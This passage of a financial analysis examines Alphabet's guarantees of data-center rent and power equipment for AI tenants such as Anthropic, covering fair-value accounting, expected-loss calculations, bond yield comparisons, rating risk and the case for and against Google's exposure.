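Including the power-equipment guarantees, Alphabet's signed and promised support totals $98.5 billion, but that figure combines very different risks. A data-center backstop can last 15 years, and its risk usually depends on whether an AI company pays its rent. The power-equipment guarantees have so far lasted months, and they support electricity that Google wants for itself. If Google had to pay, it could probably use the equipment or, since turbines are scarce, sell it.

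Alphabet accounts for the data-center backstops as derivatives, but treats the power-equipment promises as ordinary financial guarantees. It judged the fair value of the power-equipment guarantees in June to be immaterial.

### How Alphabet accounts for the backstops

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an exchange rate. A credit derivative's value depends on whether someone defaults. Alphabet records its backstops as liabilities at fair value and updates its estimate of that value every quarter.

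If the estimate rises by $100 million because a tenant looks weaker, Alphabet's profit before tax falls by $100 million, even if the tenant hasn't missed a payment. If the tenant recovers, Alphabet books a gain. Meta, by contrast, has recorded nothing for its Hyperion guarantee.

Alphabet's balance sheet does not include the projects' own debt. Alphabet has concluded that it does not direct the activities that most affect these companies' results, so it does not have to consolidate their accounts.

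| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | $16,940 million | $43,785 million |
| Fair value of the liability | $69 million | $815 million |
| Fair value as a share of the notional amount | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The liability grew by $746 million in six months but reduced Alphabet's profit by only $77 million. Alphabet recorded a $147 million loss on the liability in the first quarter and a $70 million gain in the second.

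Most of the other $669 million was probably the starting value of new guarantees. If Google signs a guarantee that it values at $100 million and receives a fee worth the same, it can record a liability and a matching asset without a loss. If most of the $669 million did arise this way, Alphabet valued its new guarantees at about 2.5% of their notional amount, six times the rate for the older ones. The rate may be higher because the new guarantees run longer or cover weaker tenants.

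Even 2.5% is small compared with what Google has charged. At the end of 2025, the TeraWulf warrants alone were worth about $845 million, twelve times the liability that Alphabet recorded for all its backstops. The warrants had gained value since Google received them, but even their initial value of $520 million was far more than Google expected to lose, unless its estimate of the liability already takes some of those benefits into account.

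### How $43.8 billion becomes $815 million

Alphabet says it makes the estimate by weighting possible outcomes by their probability, using default rates, interest rates and its rights under the contracts. It does not publish the default rates. Accountants classify the estimate as Level 3, which means it relies on assumptions that outsiders cannot check against market prices.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the number can be so small:

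expected cost = amount guaranteed at default × chance of default × share Google cannot recover × discount for time

Suppose any default comes after five years, when tenants have paid enough to reduce the guarantees to 75% of their original size, or $32.8 billion. If Google takes over the buildings and recovers 70% of that amount by using or subletting them, it loses $9.9 billion. At a 4% interest rate, that loss is equivalent to $8.1 billion today. If the chance of default is 10%, the expected cost is $810 million, almost exactly what Alphabet recorded.

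Other assumptions give the same answer. The table keeps the five years, the 75% and the 4%, and changes only how much Google can recover:

| Share of the exposure that Google recovers | Chance of default that gives $815 million |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% |
| None | 3% |

Investors therefore cannot tell from the $815 million how Alphabet views the tenants or the buildings. The figure is consistent with a fairly pessimistic view of the tenants, if Google expects to find a use for the buildings, or with great confidence in the tenants and little in the buildings.

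The timing of a default matters almost as much. If it came after ten years instead of five, and the guarantees had shrunk to 40% of their original size, a 10% chance of default would cost only $355 million. A very early default can also cost little, because most of the guarantees had not yet taken effect in June.

#### If the chance of default doubles

The expected cost rises in proportion to the chance of default. If Alphabet doubled its estimate of that chance and changed nothing else, the liability would grow from $815 million to $1.63 billion. The extra $815 million would reduce profit, but it equals about 2% of Alphabet's second-quarter operating income of $40.8 billion.

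A slump would also make the data centers harder to reuse, so Google would probably recover less after a default. If the chance of default doubled from 10% to 20% and the share that Google could not recover doubled from 30% to 60%, the liability would quadruple to about $3.3 billion.

Alphabet warned investors in its June report that if its partners failed or the industry ran into trouble, it could "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy." The low fair value depends heavily on Google being able to redeploy that capacity.

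An actual default would cost Google much more than any of these estimates. In the five-year example, Google loses $9.9 billion if all the tenants default and it recovers 70%, or $19.7 billion if it recovers 40%. An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies can expect yearly losses close to the average, but nearly all of Google's backstops depend on Anthropic, so Google's loss is more likely to be either close to zero or many billions of dollars. The $815 million is an average of those outcomes and doesn't measure how large the worst losses could be.

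### The backstops beside Alphabet's other commitments

Alphabet's operations generated $127.1 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, Alphabet would need about three and a half months to cover its $48.0 billion of signed backstops, or seven months to cover its $98.5 billion of signed and promised support. Nvidia and Broadcom would both need longer to cover their own commitments.

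However, Alphabet is already spending all of that cash. Its capital expenditure over the same nine months was $132.0 billion, mostly on servers and data centers. In the third quarter, it spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

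Google would therefore have to cover a large default by drawing on savings, borrowing more, or building less for itself. At the end of June, Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities. About $80 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell, but the rest was more than three times the value of the signed backstops.

If Google took over the leases, it would pay rent over many years, not all at once. Even if the rent totaled $96 billion, twice the notional amount, Google would pay $8 billion a year over 12 years, or about 5% of Alphabet's current operating cash flow.

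The backstops are also small compared with what Alphabet has agreed to pay on its own account. At the end of September 2026, its commitments looked like this:

| Commitment | Amount | When Alphabet pays |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of equipment, energy and content | $924.4 billion | As suppliers deliver |
| Its own leases that have not begun | $130.5 billion | After the leases begin |
| Signed data-center backstops | $48.0 billion | If a tenant defaults |
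| Promised data-center backstops | $27.7 billion | If Google signs them and a tenant defaults |
| Power-equipment guarantees | $22.8 billion | If a power supplier fails to pay |

Alphabet expects to pay the first two amounts in full. Together they are 22 times its signed backstops, and they are growing faster. Its leases that had not yet begun rose from $42.6 billion in September 2025 to $85.2 billion in June 2026 and $130.5 billion in September 2026. The last increase, in a single quarter, was almost as large as all the backstops Google had signed since 2025.

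If demand for AI computing fell sharply, tenants might fail and trigger the backstops. Google would then be taking over their buildings just as it had to start paying for new data centers of its own under those leases.

### Whether the guarantees threaten Alphabet's rating

张 reports that rating agencies and market analysts so far think Alphabet's cash flow is strong enough to support the guarantees, and that they note Google has reduced its risk by taking warrants from developers.

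The cash-flow argument is the stronger of the two. If every tenant in the five-year example defaulted and Google recovered only 40%, the $19.7 billion loss would be less than two months of Alphabet's operating cash flow. The warrants offer much less protection because they would probably lose most of their value in the same default.

Alphabet's ordinary borrowing has changed its finances more than the backstops have. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion in September 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026. The increase in the first half of 2026 was $51.6 billion, more than the maximum cost of all the signed backstops. Alphabet sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. It also raised $49.6 billion from new stock in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and another $12.4 billion in the third quarter. Before June, it had not sold new shares in more than two decades,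 according to 张.

Alphabet lists the backstops alongside its debt and leases among the obligations that could harm its financial condition. A rating agency would probably also consider them together with the company's heavy borrowing to build for AI. The backstops alone look too small to cause a downgrade, but they could contribute to one if Google had to take over buildings while its own new data centers stood half empty and its cloud customers were cutting back.

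A small downgrade of Alphabet would barely affect the developers' lenders. If S&P lowered Alphabet's rating one step, from AA+ to AA, it would still be seven steps above the BBB− rating of the River Bend notes.

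## Which losses move to the guarantor and which do not

Google's backstops apply only when a tenant stops paying for a data center that has already opened. Most other losses stay with the developer and its lenders.

| Risk | Who normally bears it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay or overrun | The developer, then the lenders | River Bend's contract has a guaranteed maximum price. Higher rent at Meridian Arc later repays some overruns. |
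| A permit ban or late power | The developer, then the lenders | At Hubbard, Google also backs power payments, but only once the campus is running. |
| Tenant default after delivery | Google, up to the agreed limits | At Hawesville, TeraWulf and its lenders bear it again once Anthropic has held a strong rating. |
| A low building value when the lease ends | The owner, then any lenders still owed money | At Hyperion, Meta pays up to $28 billion. |
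| Refinancing | The owner and the lenders whose debt falls due | River Bend's rent repays its whole debt by 2042. |
| Failure of the guarantor | The lenders and the owner | None known |

### Losses that stay with developers and lenders

Until a building opens, its lenders depend on the developer's promise to finish it. TeraWulf made that promise at Lake Mariner. Epoch AI suspects that possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support explain why the bonds still pay 7.75%.

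A developer can also default on its own debt while its tenant is financially healthy. Under the bridge loan that TeraWulf arranged for Hawesville in March 2026, TeraWulf and its subsidiary had to keep $100 million of liquidity, according to the filing on Boardroom Alpha. If they had fallen below that amount, the lenders could have demanded early repayment, and a guarantee of Anthropic's rent would not have prevented it.

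Small developers have difficulty spreading political risk. Cipher's and IREN's entire development pipelines are in Texas, as Moadel points out, and Google's guarantee at Barber Lake would not help Cipher if the state blocked its next site. In Kentucky, TeraWulf and its lenders would pay for any delay caused by the local pushback Skibell reported.

If a regulator cut off the power after a building had opened, who pays would depend on lease clauses that the companies have mostly kept private. If the lease lets the tenant stop paying while it has no electricity, the tenant is not in default and Google owes nothing. If the tenant has to pay anyway, the tenant bears the loss first, and Google bears it if the tenant defaults.

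The guarantee also does not cover an owner's losses when a tenant leaves at the end of its lease. If Fluidstack left Lake Mariner after ten years, TeraWulf would own three aging buildings and would have to find another tenant or a buyer for them.

Refinancing may be the biggest risk that Google has not taken on. The original notes at Lake Mariner, Abernathy and Barber Lake fall due in 2030 and Meridian Arc's in 2031, a total of $11.6 billion. Hawesville could add $5 billion in 2031 if TeraWulf sells five-year bonds there. The owners will have repaid some of this debt from rent by then, but several of them will be asking the same investors for money at about the same time.

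### Expected losses on $1 billion of debt

A simple formula shows how much a late start weakens a guarantee:

expected loss = probability of default × (amount owed − recovery)

Suppose a project company borrows $1 billion for five years, pays only interest until the end, and needs two years to finish its building. The tenant has an 8% chance of failing during construction and a 12% chance of failing in the three years after that. Lenders could recover $400 million from an unfinished building and $600 million from a finished one.

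Without a guarantee, defaults during construction cost the lenders an average of 8% × ($1,000 million − $400 million) = $48 million. Later defaults cost them an average of 12% × ($1,000 million − $600 million) = $48 million.

| When the tenant fails | No guarantee | Full guarantee of the debt | Guarantee that starts after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | $48 million | $0 | $48 million |
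| After opening | $48 million | $0 | $0 |
| Lenders' expected loss | $96 million | $0 | $48 million |

The late guarantee covers 60% of the likely defaults but removes only half of the expected loss, because the defaults it misses leave lenders with an unfinished building, which is worth less. Lenders with no guarantee would need about 1.9 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. The late guarantee cuts that to about one point.

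The zero in the middle column assumes that the guarantor can pay. If there were a 1% chance that the guarantor had failed too, the lenders would expect to lose just under $1 million.

If the developer also has a separate 5% chance of running out of money during construction, that adds $30 million to the lenders' expected loss. A rent guarantee does not cover this loss. With the late guarantee, the lenders would still bear $78 million of a $126 million expected loss, or 62%. Only a guarantee of the debt itself would protect them, and Google has avoided giving one.

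#### What the guarantor takes on

The guarantor now faces the 12% chance of a default after opening. Suppose it pays off the $1 billion and ends up with the building. Its loss depends on what it can do with the space:

| What the guarantor does with the building | Value to the guarantor | Loss after a default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it, instead of building another | $900 million | $100 million | $12 million |
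| Finds a tenant at a lower rent | $600 million | $400 million | $48 million |
| Leaves most of it empty | $300 million | $700 million | $84 million |

In the middle row, the guarantee only moves the lenders' $48 million loss to the guarantor. In the top row, it makes the loss smaller, because a cloud company can move into the data center, while lenders can't run it and would have to sell it. The lenders and the guarantor together would expect to lose $60 million from tenant defaults, compared with $96 million without the guarantee. This is the best economic argument for having Google, rather than a bank or an insurer, provide the guarantee.

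The guarantor might have to take over the lease instead. Say the rent is $140 million a year and twelve years remain, for a total of $1.68 billion. If Google moves in and would have paid the same rent elsewhere, it loses nothing. If it spends a year finding a subtenant that pays 60% of the rent, it gets back $924 million over the other eleven years and loses $756 million.

### What bond investors charge

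In principle, the difference in interest between bonds with and without Google's support should reflect what the support is worth. Anthropic's chip financing included two otherwise similar groups of notes, one with a guarantee and one without, but none of the building projects has sold such a pair. The closest available comparison is between different projects that borrowed at about the same time.

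Morgan Stanley sold three data-center bonds within about a week in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Meridian Arc, whose rent Google backs, paid 6.25%. Edged Compute, which rents to CoreWeave and a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, paid 7.5%. Core Scientific, which is developing six data centers for CoreWeave, paid about 7.9%.

The table sets these beside pairs from other months. Amazon leases the Cipher site in the last row directly, with no separate guarantor.

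| When | Google or Amazon behind the rent | CoreWeave behind the rent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 7.125% (Cipher, Google) | 10% (Applied Digital) | 2.9 points |
| April 2026 | 6.25% (Meridian Arc, Google) | 7.5% (Edged Compute, partly CoreWeave) | 1.25 points |
| April 2026 | 6.25% (Meridian Arc, Google) | 7.9% (Core Scientific) | 1.7 points |
| Mid-2026 | About 6.25% (Cipher, Amazon) | 7% (Applied Digital) | 0.75 points |

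The Amazon figure comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*, and the two Applied Digital figures come from The Next Web's *CoreWeave's borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

Investors charged the same 6.25% whether Google guaranteed the rent or Amazon owed it. Similarly, in the comparison between River Bend and Beacon Point, a direct lease with a hyperscaler was only slightly cheaper to finance. Neither Google nor Amazon pays rent before a building opens, so the lenders bore the construction risk in both cases.

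CoreWeave, the comparison used here for a tenant without a guarantor, is a stronger credit than Fluidstack, the tenant at Meridian Arc. CoreWeave had $5.13 billion of revenue in 2025 and a contract backlog of more than $66 billion, The Next Web reports. Fluidstack has no credit rating, and without Google, Meridian Arc's lenders would have been relying on it. Google's backing therefore probably saved Meridian Arc more than 1.25 points, if anyone would have lent $5.7 billion without it.

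TeraWulf needed to save a little over three percentage points to recover the cost of the warrants it gave Google in August 2025. The 2.9-point gap that November suggests the warrants were about a fair price at the time, though they would have looked expensive at April's gaps.

#### Separating the guarantee from the market

Applied Digital's two bonds were for the same North Dakota campus and the same tenant, and neither had Google's support, yet the yield fell by three percentage points in about half a year, more than any of the gaps in the table. Comparing Lake Mariner's 7.75% from October 2025 with Applied Digital's 7% from mid-2026 would therefore make Google's guarantee appear to have raised the yield.

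Part of the fall came from a drop in CoreWeave's perceived default risk. The yearly cost of insuring its debt against default fell from 8.81% in December to 4.52%, after Meta committed another $21 billion to it. But borrowers with stronger backing also paid less. Cipher's rate fell from 7.125% in November to 6.125% in February, according to The Energy Mag's *Miner Weekly* (2026).

Debt for Meta's Hyperion campus was rated A+ and yielded 6.58% in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Six months later, River Bend paid 6.192%, even though its notes were rated five steps lower. Google's promise is surely not that much better than Meta's, so the change in the market must explain much of the difference.

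CoreWeave's loans allow a rougher but useful check. Lenders priced them as a margin over a benchmark rate, so comparing the margins excludes changes in general interest rates.

| Date | Customers behind the loan | Margin over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Meta | 2.25 points |
| May 2026 | Two large customers rated below investment grade | 4.5 points |
| November 2026 | Meta | 3.25 points |

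The March loan was rated A3, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026), and Capital Brief reports that it was supported by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion. Moody's rated the May loan Ba2 (The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*). The last margin is what banks were offering investors, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), and could still change.

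Replacing Meta with weaker customers added 2.25 points within about two months. Waiting from March to November added one point for the same customer, although the November loan may also differ in other important ways, such as its rating. A change in market mood can therefore add almost half as many points as a change from an excellent customer to a risky one.

The News International reports that enthusiasm for data-center stocks faded in the third quarter of 2026, and Faisal writes that pickier investors have been pushing up the cost of AI-related debt. So if TeraWulf has to pay 8% at Hawesville, the rate would not by itself show that lenders think less of Google's promise there than at Meridian Arc.

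#### Maturity and stage of construction

Repayment schedules also affect the price, and they differ even among bonds sold in the same week. Core Scientific agreed to repay 11.5% of its debt each year and Edged Compute 4.5%, while most junk-bond borrowers repay no principal until maturity. Advisor Perspectives explains that early repayment reassures investors lending against unfinished buildings. Core Scientific still paid a higher interest rate than Edged Compute, so investors must have seen some other risk, possibly that all six of its sites depend on CoreWeave.

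The two borrowers in the mid-2026 row, Cipher and Applied Digital, probably benefited from having projects that were further along. Cipher was raising money for the remaining costs of its Amazon site, and Applied Digital was adding a fourth building to an existing campus. Meridian Arc was starting from scratch with inexperienced builders and very little equity, yet it paid no more than Cipher, which again suggests that Google's support was worth a lot.

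Even with Google's backing, Meridian Arc's debt carries some extra cost. Debt with a similar rating yielded 5.83% on average in April, 0.42 percentage points less than Meridian Arc's. On $5.7 billion, the difference is about $24 million a year, which compensates investors for the risks Google did not remove and for the newness of the market.

Allowing for all this, Google's support probably lowered borrowing costs by one to two percentage points in the calm market of spring 2026 and by about three in the nervous market of late 2025. The support is worth most when lenders are afraid, so Google should want the most in return at those times.

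### Volta: an Anthropic project without Google

Volta Infra Holdings, a startup founded in 2026, is raising about $5 billion for a project in Norway with Anthropic as its customer. None of the published accounts mentions a guarantee from Google. The site will use Nvidia's chips, so a guarantee would not have helped Google sell TPUs.

Volta leases the 121-megawatt Tydal campus from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer for 16 years and can leave after ten, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Volta over six years. If the rent is level, Volta owes Bitdeer about $294 million a year, so it would need another $1.2 billion to cover the four years between the end of Anthropic's contract and its first chance to leave the lease.

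Volta's lenders are less exposed to this problem than Bitdeer is. Anthropic would pay Volta about $1.67 billion a year, leaving $1.37 billion after rent. Even at 10% interest, Volta could repay $5 billion over six years with payments of $1.15 billion a year if electricity and other running costs stayed below about $220 million a year. The lenders could be fully repaid before Anthropic's contract ended, while Bitdeer would still have years of rent to collect from Volta, a startup.

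For 121 megawatts of computers in Norway, a bank provides part of the backing that Google provides elsewhere. According to Park, in *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*, J.P. Morgan has issued a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not. If the letter covers Anthropic's payments, it is enough for about nine months of them. A bank would have no use for the computers, so it has more reason than Google to limit how much it guarantees.

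Bitdeer gave up no shares or warrants and still owns the whole campus, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. But it has to finish the site, and it had only about $298 million of cash at the end of March after losing $159.5 million in the first quarter.

When banks offered Volta's debt to investors in October 2026, it came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision, and lenders were nervous, according to DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*. The lack of a guarantor may not fully explain this, because the banks at Hubbard put off selling their bonds that same autumn even though Google was involved. Volta is also younger than any other borrower in these deals, and most of its $5 billion must pay for computers, since Bitdeer owns the building. The deal shows that investors will consider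 lending on Anthropic's contract without Google's backing if they are paid more, but not how much less Volta would have paid with it.

### The case that Google is being prudent

Google's main reason for taking these risks is to sell chips. It reportedly expects TPU sales to far exceed what the guarantees could cost.

Anthropic's first big batch of TPUs cost about $35 billion for a gigawatt. At that price, a rough estimate is that the 2.4 gigawatts of data centers Google was backing in August 2026 would hold about $84 billion of equipment, almost twice the $43.8 billion of guarantees it had signed by June. The chips will also wear out long before the leases end, so each building could need a second or third set.

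Google is also likely to receive its share of the price early, when the racks arrive. If Anthropic failed two years later, Google would keep that money, and Broadcom and the chip lenders would bear the loss on the chips.

Only part of the $84 billion in sales would be profit for Google, which has to share the money with Broadcom and many other suppliers. Anthropic would also have bought some of the TPUs without any guarantee. If Google earned 25% on the TPUs and a third of the sales depended on its guarantees, they would bring in about $7 billion of extra profit. That would exceed the expected loss as long as the chance of losing $19.7 billion, as in the worse of the earlier examples, is below about 36%. Google's reported estimate is therefore plausible, but the margin is thinner than a comparison of total sales with total obligations implies.

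Google's direct rewards are smaller. They include warrants in TeraWulf and Cipher, the stake it expects at Hubbard and the fee at Hawesville. Of these, only the fee keeps its value when a tenant fails.

Google also needs data centers for its own use. If it had to take over every guaranteed building while demand was strong, it could use them and sign fewer new leases for a few months. In that respect, each guarantee resembles an option on a data center that someone else paid to build.

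Jordan Chalfin of the credit-research firm CreditSights is not very concerned about the headline total, partly because Google's exposure falls as the leases run down, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026). Fitch's Anubhav Arora notes that Google had more than $185 billion in operating cash flow over twelve months, nearly four times its signed backstops.

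### The case against: one failure, four losses

Google's exposure to Anthropic goes well beyond the guarantees:

- As a shareholder, it owned about 14% of Anthropic before the November listing and had agreed to invest up to $40 billion more.
- As a supplier, it sells Anthropic cloud services and earns money from its TPUs.
- As a creditor, it is owed whatever Anthropic has not yet paid on its bills.
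- As a guarantor, it had signed $48.0 billion of backstops by the end of September 2026, nearly all of which depend on Anthropic.

If Anthropic failed, Google would take a loss on all of these at once. Anthropic's debt to Google could also grow after the failure, because a guarantor that pays a tenant's rent normally tries to recover the money from the tenant, which here would be bankrupt.

Google's Anthropic shares are probably the largest of the four positions. Its 14% stake is worth more than all the signed backstops if Anthropic's market value is above about $343 billion, and it almost certainly is, since Anthropic has just sold $81 billion of shares in one offering. Much of what Google could lose on the stake is profit on earlier investments rather than money it spent, whereas paying out on the guarantees would require new cash.

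If Google had invested the full $40 billion and lost all of it, along with the $19.7 billion on its guarantees, it would have lost about $60 billion, a third of the yearly cash flow that Arora cites. That total excludes any losses on its older shares or from lost sales. Alphabet could survive a loss of that size, but its operations already bring in less than it spends on data centers.

Such a large position could also distort Google's decisions. If Anthropic ran short of cash, Google might lend it money or let it pay late, partly to avoid triggering the guarantees. That might save a sound company from a temporary shortage, or put more money into a company that was going to fail anyway. Lenders to the data centers benefit from this incentive without paying for it.

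The average quality of the guarantees may fall as the program grows. Mike Best, who manages junk-bond and loan portfolios at Barings, told Bloomberg that the best deals in fast-growing sectors generally come first and investors take more risk later. Google's signed backstops grew more than sevenfold in the year to September 2026.

#### Could Google fill the buildings itself?

Google could argue that it would still want the data centers if Anthropic failed, but the strength of that argument depends on why Anthropic failed.

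The reply is strong if Anthropic lost its customers to competitors, because people would still be using AI and those competitors would need computers. If Google's own Gemini models had taken the business, Google would need more space just as it received some. It would lose money on its Anthropic shares, but the guarantees would cost it little, and a building at an old rent could even be a bargain.

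If Google could not agree with Broadcom or the chip lenders to leave the TPUs in the buildings, it would need new ones. At $35 million per megawatt, equipping the 401 megawatts at Hawesville would cost about $14 billion, roughly three times the estimated cost of developing the campus.

The reply fails if demand for AI computing drops across the industry. Google would already have signed too many leases of its own, and other companies would be trying to get rid of similar space. David Saitowitz of the investment firm ICG told Bloomberg that the industry would probably overbuild at some point but had not yet done so.

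In the $1 billion example, Google's expected loss was $12 million when it could always use the building. The 12% chance of default could instead consist of a 4% chance that the tenant fails by itself, leaving Google with a building worth $900 million, and an 8% chance that an industry slump causes the default and leaves the building worth $300 million. The expected loss would then be 4% × $100 million + 8% × $700 million, or $60 million, which is five times as much for the same chance of default.

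The reply can also fail for a single building even when the market is good. A remote site may not meet Google's needs, and a building whose power plant has broken down is of no use to any tenant. A few such buildings would be a minor problem for Google, but it would take a serious loss if dozens stood empty in a slump.

At its size in September 2026, the program looks like a reasonable risk for Google. Google can afford it, it supports a chip business that could be worth far more, and Google would have a use for the space in many possible failures. Adding more guarantees for Anthropic is harder to justify, because each one increases the loss in the one situation where Google could not fill the buildings. Guaranteeing rent for other AI companies would protect Google if Anthropic alone got into trouble, but a slump that ruined Anthropic would probably hurt those tenants too.
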